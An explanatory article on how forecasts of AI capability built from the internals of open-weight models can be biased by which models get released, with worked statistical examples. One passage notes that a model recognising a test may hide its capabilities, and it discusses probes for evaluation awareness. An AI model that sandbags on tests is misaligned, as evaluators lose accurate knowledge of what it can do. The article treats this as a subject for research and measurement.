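# Selection bias in AI capability forecasts built from the internals of open-weight models

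## Forecasting AI capabilities from measurements inside models

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do before anyone has tested them. Forecasters usually extend trends in test scores. Some instead use measurements taken inside the models, which require access that outsiders have to only some models.

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are up to many billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. When a user enters a text, the network combines it with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how networks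 work internally, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

A training recipe is everything the developer chooses in making a model. It includes the architecture, the data and the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It also includes any distillation (training on the outputs of another, usually stronger model) and post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. A model family is a group of models that share the central parts of one recipe and often differ mainly in size.

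Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders see only the model's outputs, if anything, as when they use ChatGPT in a browser. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, on which a developer may release weights with little documentation or under a restrictive licence.

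### Four kinds of internal metric

An internal metric is a number computed from a model's weights or activations rather than its answers. Four kinds matter most for forecasting.

The most intuitive measurement is the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier or single direction that reads a property from activations. The researcher records activations for inputs with known labels, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. In a well-known example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the board. Non-linear probes could still recover the position of the discs from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe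 also works if its labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy then reached 99.6% in the best layer, compared with about 75% with the colour labels and at most 37% for a network with random weights. Many researchers take such results as a sign of a world model, an internal picture of the situation behind the text. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support for this view from several other language models.

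Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, passed the names of nearly 40,000 places through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. The probes explained 88% of the variance in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 91% in the largest (70 billion). For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the figure rose from 22% to 36%. Because these figures rise with model size, they are obvious candidates for extrapolation, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a model may not use a property that a probe can decode. Nanda and colleagues tested for this in the Othello case by pushing the activations along the probe's directions. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. Second, probe results may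 depend on how a model was trained as well as its size. Probes did much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, an older open family, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Some metrics can be computed from a model's weights alone, without any input text. One is the effective rank of a weight matrix. A matrix acts more strongly along some directions than others, and its effective rank is high when that strength is spread evenly across many directions and low when a few dominate. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's last internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

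The same strengths form a distribution called the weight spectrum, whose shape is also a metric. In trained networks the spectrum tends to be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. Earlier work had linked the heaviness of the tail to model quality. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical explanation and derives a score from the final layer's weights alone. The score tracks test performance in image classifiers and in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. Part of its appeal is that it requires only the weights, not the training or test data, which developers often keep private.

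The last kind compares two models. A representation is the pattern of activations a model uses to encode an input, and two models have similar representations if they place the same inputs close together. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity with 1,024 images and their captions. For each pair, they looked up the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Much of the interest in this measure comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike.

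### Two kinds of forecast

A representation-based forecast uses a trend in an internal metric, or the metric's relation to capability, to make predictions about models that nobody has yet measured. Either one can fail to hold for those models even if the other does.

In a trend forecast, the researcher plots the metric against model size and extends the curve. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) fitted probes in 15 open-weight models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. It reports that the signal strengthens with size along a power law (a curve on which each doubling of size multiplies the metric by the same factor) and proposes using the curve to forecast larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language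 Models* (2026) found no such uniform trend in 11 models from three families. Even where a trend holds, it predicts only the metric, and predicting what a larger model would do with a stronger internal signal takes a further inference.

The other exercise predicts capability from the metric. The researcher fits the relation between the two on models where both are known, then applies it to a model where only the metric is known. Herbst and colleagues provide data for such a forecast from 21 open-weight generative language models. Similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions. It showed no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When similarity was measured with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the MMLU correlation fell to 0.46. The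 metric might therefore predict knowledge tolerably well but not mathematical ability.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested effective rank more stringently by training 108 small models with deliberately varied batch size, weight decay and other settings. The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones, and none of the geometric metrics in the study reliably predicted performance on later tasks. Wilson and colleagues report better results with a different metric, but for language models they show them only within one family at a time. Their derivation also drops terms that cancel only between models trained on the same dataset, so their work does not establish that the metric can rank models from different laboratories.

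Extending a trend to a new model requires only the model's size, but converting an internal metric into a capability estimate requires measuring that metric, which requires the model's weights. If the model is closed or does not exist yet, the forecaster has to project the metric first and then convert it, so an error in the projection carries over into the capability estimate.

### Why look inside when benchmark trends exist

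Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, measure capability directly and can be used on closed models, so forecasters who prefer an internal metric need to justify that choice.

One reason is that benchmarks saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its observed ceiling and the differences between their scores are within statistical noise. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation. Once scores level off near a benchmark's ceiling, their trend is little help in predicting the next model's capabilities.

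Outputs can also lag behind what a model has learned. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined a Pythia model with a billion parameters early in its training. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model's own unembedding matrix favoured "is", but applying the matrix from the end of training to the same internal state favoured "are". The state already held the information that the subject was plural, though a benchmark would have recorded a failure. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used a similar lag to forecast when models would become able to continue a repeated sequence. Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seed. An internal component that attends to the previous token formed first, and its appearance predicted the ability a median of 975 training steps ahead. A rule based on training loss, the error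 that training reduces, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. However, in an artificial language that rewarded the same component for other reasons, the component-based signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not form.

Both studies followed individual training runs through checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. They are therefore stronger evidence for using internal measurements as an early warning inside a laboratory than for using them to compare finished models from different developers.

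Hidden capabilities give outsiders a stronger reason to measure models' internals. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, which is why researchers are interested in probes for evaluation awareness. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can mask a capability that simple changes to the model restore. Test scores would miss capabilities hidden in either way, but an internal metric might detect them.

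### What each level of access permits

Evaluators commonly speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The table sets out the steps that matter for forecasting.

| What outsiders receive | What they can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text output (black-box) | Score answers on benchmarks | The model's confidence; every metric computed directly from internals |
| Token probabilities (one form of grey-box access) | Estimate confidence; compare how probable the model finds two versions of a sentence | Weights and activations |
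| Weights, with the code to run them | Compute all four kinds of internal metric; fine-tune the model | The effect of particular training data; the order in which abilities arose |
| Weights, training data, training code and checkpoints | Follow a metric through training; check whether test questions were in the data | Other runs of the same recipe, unless the developer releases them |

Outsiders usually have only black-box access to the most capable models. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful systems run on their providers' machines and accept only queries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies could let evaluators examine activations through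 a controlled interface without handing over the weights. This would also help forecasters, but each company would have to agree to it.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask what research can legitimately conclude at each level of openness. They judge closed models "generally unsuitable" for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains how they work, for three reasons. First, providers change their systems, sometimes without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Second, a closed product wraps the language model in hidden instructions, filters and tools, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced the score. Third, providers withhold information, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed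 model that exposes its internal states.

These reasons matter more for some kinds of research than for others. Michaelov and colleagues grant that a provider could in principle keep its model versions fixed, which would let researchers compare closed systems as whole products without claiming to know why one does better. They also accept closed models for existence proofs, since a single success shows that some system can do the task. They reject closed models entirely for work on internal mechanisms, which is hard to dispute because researchers can't access the internals they would need to measure. Open weights are only sometimes enough, since questions about the influence of training also require training data or checkpoints.

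Text outputs may offer a partial way to study the internals of closed models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) reports that text outputs alone revealed a substantial part of how eight open-weight models arrange words internally, and suggests that the same procedure could work on closed models. But checking the results against real activations required access to the weights, so applying the method to closed models means assuming that text and activations are related in the same way there.

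Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever they can. That is sound advice for studying language models in general, but a forecaster who wants to know about the frontier, the most capable systems of the day, cannot simply choose a different subject. The pool, meaning the models used to fit the forecast, has to be open-weight, while the target population, meaning the models the forecast is supposed to describe, usually consists of closed frontier systems. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* lists this among its limitations. Several leading models were available only as black boxes, so the study could not establish whether its pattern holds for them.

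Developers choose which weights to release, so the open-weight models used to build these forecasts are not a random sample of the models the forecasts are meant to cover. Open-weight and closed models differ in capability, training data, distillation and post-training, and these differences can cause a systematic error called selection bias. The usual check would be to measure the internals of a few closed models and see whether they fit the forecast curve, but outsiders cannot do this.

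## Which models get measured and how they differ from the closed frontier

A model contributes a data point to a representation-based forecast only if its developer releases the weights, a researcher can afford to run it, the metric works on its architecture, and the researcher keeps the result in the analysis. Some kinds of model are more likely than others to meet each condition, so the models in the final analysis differ from closed models and also from open-weight models as a whole.

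### From released weights to the final plot

Developers often publish the weights of one model and withhold those of a stronger one, so outsiders can study the internals of only the weaker model. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of capability from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8.

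Running a large model is expensive. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models that a university institute in Abu Dhabi released with their training data and code. The weights take up 18 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model, 70 gigabytes for the 32-billion model and 758 gigabytes for the 375-billion model. At the same precision, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 5.6 terabytes and would have to be spread over many processors.

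Many researchers who study internals therefore work with smaller models. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor the study that fitted a power law to evaluation awareness went beyond 70 billion parameters. That was the size of the largest Llama-2 model when Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2023. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many, so a sample that stops at 70 billion underrepresents even open-weight models. The K2 Team did run Kimi K3 on its own servers, though only to score its answers, which suggests that the obstacle is mostly cost.

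The mixture-of-experts design used in many of the largest open-weight models causes a different problem, which affects metrics computed from weights. In this design, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 experts in most layers and picks eight for each token, plus one more that handles every token, so it uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters at a time. A metric that summarises a layer's weight matrix has one obvious matrix to use in a conventional, "dense" model, but in K2-Horizon the researcher has to decide how to combine the matrices of nearly two hundred experts. Probes that read the activations passed between layers avoid this difficulty because both designs have those activations.

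Mixture-of-experts models also make it unclear what "size" means on a plot. The K2 Team trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion on the same data. The two score within a few points of each other on every benchmark, yet the second uses only about one-seventh as many parameters per token (its "active" parameters). The models are therefore close together on a plot of total parameters but far apart on a plot of active parameters. The choice also affects how far a forecast has to extrapolate. Kimi K3 has forty times as many total parameters as a dense 70-billion-parameter model, but its 104 billion active parameters are only about one and a half times as many.

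Researchers can also drop models when fitting the curve, as one evaluation-awareness study did with Qwen models. If they drop the models that fit worst, the published trend will look more regular than it is in the full data.

### The capability gap and what an average hides

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the gap at around three months. The gap also changes with each round of releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on 1 September 2026, after several large open-weight models came out that summer.

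The lag is longer for some abilities. According to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, the gap in cyber capabilities was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, the gap was about 7 months. The lag can also vary within one field. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks but like one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks.

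These lags are rough estimates. The usual method is to pick a score and count the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model over a threshold tends to have had some luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances at a lucky score, which makes the lag look longer. It is also unclear which date the lag applies to. DeepSeek-R1 reached one level 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and that figure could describe the lag at the time of either release.

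A comparison in *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, shows how much the choice of task and model matters. The K2 Team gave 11 models 200 mathematics preprints and asked them to find errors, such as broken proof steps and claims that went beyond the proofs. Most of the 717 known issues came from corrections that the preprints' authors later made. The table gives the percentage of these issues that each of seven models found.

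| Model | Weights | All issues | 47 serious issues | Issues in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1 | 83.0 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8 | 80.9 | 29.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9 | 78.7 | 44.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5 | 89.4 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.8 | 68.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Closed | 21.6 | 53.2 | 13.3 |

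The best closed model leads the best open one by 26 points, but the next three closed models lead it by less than 3. On serious issues, GLM-5.3 beats all of them except GPT-6 Astra, which leads it by three issues out of 47. The closed models alone span 56 points, so a forecaster has to specify which closed models the forecast is about.

The 26-point lead probably overstates GPT-6 Astra's advantage. It reported about 15 issues per paper, against 2 to 7 for the other models, and the scoring did not penalise false alarms. The model that judged the answers also came from OpenAI, and the K2 Team did not check whether this helped OpenAI's entries. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at medium reasoning effort while the rest ran at their maximum, so the near-tie in the middle of the table may overstate how well the open models compare.

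These gaps may be uneven partly because of how developers obtain training material. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the tasks the industry cares about shift every 12 to 18 months. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises with automatic scoring. Laboratories that follow closely behind, many of them Chinese, buy these later at a steep discount. On this account, open-weight models should come closest to closed models on established tasks such as coding and trail further in newer areas such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private. Lambert admits that evidence on the newer areas is very limited. If the account is right, it is a problem for forecasters, because they can fit the relation between a metric and capability only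 on tasks with plenty of scores, and open-weight and closed models are most alike on those tasks.

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can query. Epoch AI's table lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but gives it no score. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, so a forecast about the most capable models in existence has to extrapolate further than the published gap suggests, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

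### Gaps in the public record

Forecasters also need to know how the models in each group were made and how they perform on demanding tasks, but the public record is incomplete, and the gaps differ between open and closed models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to relate capability to training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. Costa measured capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a person, and finds the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

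Costa assembled records for 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, up to 12 August 2026, and describes them as an audit sample, not a census. All 35 open-weight models had an estimate of training compute, but none had a time horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both, all of them closed. METR had estimated time horizons for some DeepSeek and Qwen models in earlier work, and judged the mid-2025 DeepSeek models to be about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, but Costa's record uses a later version of the measurements.

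Forecasters can safely ignore missing values only if the gaps are unrelated to what they are estimating. Costa argues that this condition fails here, because whether a developer discloses compute depends on how it distributes its models, on company practice and on the date. Which horizons are available depends largely on what METR chooses to test, and its measurements account for 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's record.

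The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released three months earlier, have almost identical ECI scores of 142.2 and 142.0. But Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about eight times as much compute to train. If a forecaster had no compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used the one for an open-weight model with the same score, the estimate would be about eight times too low. Collecting data on more open-weight models would not reveal the mistake.

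Internal metrics make the problem worse because they require open weights, and in Costa's record only closed models have time horizons. An outsider therefore can't use any of the 62 systems to study how an internal metric relates to the time horizon. A forecaster has to use another capability measure that covers open-weight models, typically a benchmark score, and assume that it tracks performance on long tasks equally well for open and closed models. METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable time-horizon measurements above 16 hours.

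### Differences in training recipe

Some differences between the recipes are documented or at least estimated. Others are guesses, and for most closed models there are more guesses than facts.

Developers of large open-weight models publish total and active parameter counts, but the K2 Team had to leave those entries blank for every closed model in its comparison tables. Training compute is better covered, at least for older models. The leading open-weight models from mid-2025 to January 2026 for which Epoch AI has an estimate took roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than ten times as many, but labels that estimate speculative.

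In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had received about 20 times as much data per parameter as suggested by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 guide to the best use of a compute budget. This matters for internal metrics if probe accuracy depends on the amount of training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark suspected. No comparable series exists for closed models, so nobody outside the companies knows whether those models' data per parameter has grown similarly.

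Open weights do not guarantee a documented training recipe. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. K2-Horizon, a family of six models, is a useful exception. Four of the models share the same 22 trillion tokens of pre-training data, but their training then diverged. The largest went through reinforcement learning in five separate domains, the results were merged, and the model was then fine-tuned on examples written mainly by two other open-weight models. The 32-billion and 36-billion models had no reinforcement learning, and the smallest skipped fine-tuning. A researcher who plots a metric against size across the finished models would therefore also be comparing different kinds of post-training, though the published checkpoints allow a comparison of the four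 models before their training diverged.

Claims about what closed developers do differently are mostly inference. Lambert calls it a presumption that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed labs in the US, and thinks it would be wrong to attribute their results to that alone. Lambert also thinks commentators neglect the role of reinforcement-learning environments when they credit distillation for the progress of Chinese models, as they often do. Both practices could change how a benchmark score relates to a model's internals.

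A model's behaviour is only partial evidence of how it was post-trained. On a test of factual knowledge that the K2 Team ran, the closed GPT-5.6 Luna got 43% of questions right, against 24% for the open GLM-5.2. On the part of the test that rewards models for not inventing answers, scores varied widely within both groups. The closed models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7 and 61, and the open models GLM-5.2 and Inkling scored 74 and 32. Developers evidently make different post-training choices within each group, so whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to what those choices were.

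### A pool that changes over time

The set of developers who release weights has changed almost completely in three years. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. The four listed for 2023 came from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral, and the four for 2026 came from Z.ai and Moonshot. A plot of an internal metric against release date over this period would therefore reflect the change of developers as well as any change in capability.

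Meta's policy shows how quickly this can shift. After years of releasing the weights of its Llama models, the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from its earlier strategy. In August, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same with Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, small enough for many research groups to run, so it may well appear in more studies than a flagship would.

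The same month, Alibaba released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. In *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) notes that the company had never before opened a flagship of its "Max" class. xAI, by contrast, has opened older models such as Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 while keeping the newer Grok 4.6 closed. How far open-weight models lag the frontier therefore depends partly on the business strategies of the companies that release them.

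Safety concerns have also begun to affect releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and withheld the weights while it completed safety work. The delay was short, and the K2 Team was running the model on its own servers by November.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek went further and published a summary of its risk policy, which requires one approval for offering a model through the company's own service and another for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes three levels. A model that scores below the strongest existing open-weight model can be released after routine evaluation. One that matches or beats that model needs a further analysis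 of severe risks. If a model reaches the level of the leading frontier systems in cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, DeepSeek will not release the weights unless the analysis shows an adequate margin of safety.

The company took the document off its website the next day, so it is unclear whether the rule is in force. If DeepSeek does apply it, a model will be less likely to enter the pool the more capable it is in the areas where forecasters most want early warning.

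## When a selected sample biases a forecast

Open-weight and closed models can differ in many ways without making a forecast unreliable. The forecast is at risk if the differences change the relation between the internal metric and capability, or if the pool has no models with the metric values in question. Some notation makes these conditions exact.

Let M be a model's value on an internal metric, Y its capability, and R a feature of its training recipe, such as the amount of training data. Let S be 1 if the model is in the open pool and 0 if it is a closed target. A forecaster can use the pool to estimate E[Y | M, S=1], the average capability of open models with a given metric value, but needs E[Y | M, S=0], the same average for closed models.

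Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a hospital wants to use a risk score on patients unlike those in the original study. They call it transportability. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the same S and set out two conditions. The outcome must relate to the predictors in the same way in both populations, and every combination of predictors found in the target must be able to occur in the source. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), which predicts students' missing outcomes, describes both conditions as standard. To forecast average capability, it is enough that open and closed models have the same average capability at each value of M. Estimating the forecast's likely error requires more, because closed models could have the same average but vary more widely around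 it.

In the medical setting, researchers know the new patients' characteristics and lack only their outcomes. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) points out that researchers still cannot test whether characteristics relate to outcomes in the same way as in the original patients. With closed models, outsiders lack M instead of the outcome, so they cannot test the relation or even check whether the pool covers the closed models' values of M.

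### Splitting the error in two

Write f(m) for the height of the fitted curve at M = m. The average error of the forecast at that point is

f(m) − E[Y | M=m, S=0] = (f(m) − E[Y | M=m, S=1]) + (E[Y | M=m, S=1] − E[Y | M=m, S=0]).

The first bracket is the curve error, the distance between the fitted curve and the true average for open models. It is usually small where the pool has plenty of data and can become large where the forecaster extends the curve beyond that data. The second bracket is the population difference, the average gap in capability between open and closed models with the same metric value. If no open model has a value near m, the forecaster cannot tell from the pool how much of the error comes from each part.

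The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) has the same limit. It divides a loss of accuracy into three parts: a larger share of cases that were already hard to predict, a changed relation between predictors and outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in the original data. It can measure the change in the relation only for predictor values that both populations share. In one example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help if Maryland only has more people from groups that are hard to predict, but researchers may need new data from Maryland if similar people have different chances of employment in the two states.

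The same split applies to a trend forecast, with model size in place of M and the metric in place of Y. If the forecaster then converts the projected metric into capability using a line with a slope of 3.5, projecting the metric one unit too high raises the capability forecast by 3.5 points.

### A worked example

Suppose Y = 2M + 4R for every model, open or closed. In the pool, M has mean 3 and variance 4, R has mean 1, and their covariance is 1.5, so models with higher R tend to have higher M. The forecaster knows M and Y but not R, and fits a straight line by least squares.

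Because the line leaves out R, its slope combines the direct contribution of M with the part of R that rises alongside it:

slope = 2 + 4 × (1.5 / 4) = 3.5.

Average capability in the pool is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10. A least-squares line passes through the averages, so the intercept is 10 − 3.5 × 3 = −0.5.

For a closed model with M = 8, the forecast is 3.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 27.5. The model's true capability is 16 + 4R, so the forecast is 7.5 points too high if R = 1 (true capability 20) and 8.5 points too low if R = 5 (true capability 36). The forecast is right only if R = 2.875, the value R would reach at M = 8 if it kept rising with M as it does in the pool. A forecaster who suspects bias but does not know R cannot tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

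The bias would not be visible in the fit. If R has a variance of 1 in the pool, the line explains 87.5% of the variation in capability. If M and R are also normally distributed, a pool of 100 models gives a 95% prediction interval at M = 8 of about 22 to 33, which excludes both 20 and 36. With 10,000 models the interval hardly changes. Adding open models would make the estimate of the slope of 3.5 more precise, but R in the closed model would remain unknown.

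The split between curve error and population difference depends on the R that open models would have at M = 8. If R kept rising as it does in the pool, the curve error would be zero and the population difference would account for the whole error. If an open model with M = 8 instead had R = 2, its capability would be 24 and the curve error would be 3.5 points. The population difference would then add 4 points for the closed model with R = 1. For the closed model with R = 5 it would be −12 points, so the two parts would partly cancel.

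### Four sources of error

The worked example is a case of recipe confounding, in which a feature of the training recipe affects both the metric, M, and capability. M can then predict capability well among the open models even if the two have no direct link. Suppose open models trained on little data have M = 2 and score 10, while those trained on a lot have M = 6 and score 20. A line fitted to these models rises by 2.5 points per unit of M. A closed developer then finds an architecture that gives M = 6 with little data, without making the model more capable. The line predicts a score of 20, but the model scores 10.

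*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of confounding from research on training efficiency. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data, which developers have increasingly tuned to resemble benchmark tasks. Release date is therefore linked to both the architecture and the score. Controlled experiments show that training choices can distort internal metrics in a similar way.

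Selection on the outcome occurs when capability itself affects whether a model enters the pool, as it would have under DeepSeek's withdrawn risk policy. Suppose 100 models have a strong internal signal and 100 have a weak one. In the first group, 80 models can carry out a certain dangerous task, and in the second, 50 can. Developers release 20% of the models that can do it and 80% of those that can't.

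| Internal signal | Capable, all models | Capable, released models | Capable, withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | 64 of 68 (94%) |
| Weak | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

A forecaster who has only the released models would give a closed model with a strong signal a 50% chance of being capable, when the true figure is 94%. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves that collecting more data from such a sample does not remove the problem. Without other data or further assumptions, a researcher can recover the general relation between predictor and outcome only if selection is independent of the outcome at each value of the predictor. The paper's example is a study of a training programme in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often.

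In all three columns, the odds of being capable are four times as high for models with a strong signal as for those with a weak one. So if release depends only on a yes-or-no capability, the open pool still gives the right odds ratio, though the wrong probabilities. In practice, release also depends on business strategy and other factors, which may be related to the metric.

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection as a missing-variable problem. Among the selected cases, the part of the outcome that the predictors don't explain no longer averages zero, and a regression that ignores this attributes some of that part to the predictors. Heckman applied the idea to women's labour supply, where researchers see market wages only for women who have jobs. A standard regression on open models makes the same mistake if developers withhold models that are more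 capable than their metric values suggest.

With effect heterogeneity, the relation between the metric and capability differs across groups of models. Suppose Y = 3M in one open family and Y = M in another, and both families have the same number of models spread over the same range of M. The pooled line is then Y = 2M. At M = 6 it predicts 12, but a closed model resembling the first family would score 18 and one resembling the second would score 6. This can happen even if R is uncorrelated with M, as long as R changes how much capability goes with each unit of M and open and closed models differ in R. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) makes the corresponding point about medical treatments, whose average effect differs between populations if patients differ in characteristics that change how well the treatment works.

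Extrapolation can go wrong even when open and closed models follow the same rule. In a simulation, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh generate outcomes from the curve Y = 1 + X + 0.5X², plus noise. If X is the metric, Y is capability, and open models are spread evenly between X = 0 and X = 4, the best straight-line fit is about Y = 3X − 0.33, which stays within 1.4 points of the curve over that range. At X = 8, the line predicts about 24, while the curve gives 41. The line underestimates capability in this case, but it would overestimate it if capability levelled off at high values of the metric.

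The usual checks on a fitted model would not detect this. Researchers often hold out part of the data, fit the curve to the rest and measure its error on the held-out part. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that this gives the wrong error for a new population if that population has more of the kinds of case that the model predicts less accurately. A straight line may predict held-out open models very well because they lie between 0 and 4, like the models used to fit it.

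### Correlations created by selection

Selection can also produce a correlation between two quantities that are unrelated in the full population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Once someone reports that at least one coin landed tails, the results become dependent, because if the first coin is heads, the second must be tails.

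Suppose the four combinations of strong or weak internal signal and high or low capability are equally common among open-weight models, so that signal and capability are uncorrelated. Researchers study a model only if it has a strong signal or a high benchmark score. In their data, half of the strong-signal models are highly capable, compared with all of the weak-signal ones, and the correlation is −0.5 instead of zero. A forecaster using this data would conclude that a weak signal indicates high capability, which would be wrong for any population of closed models in which the two are unrelated.

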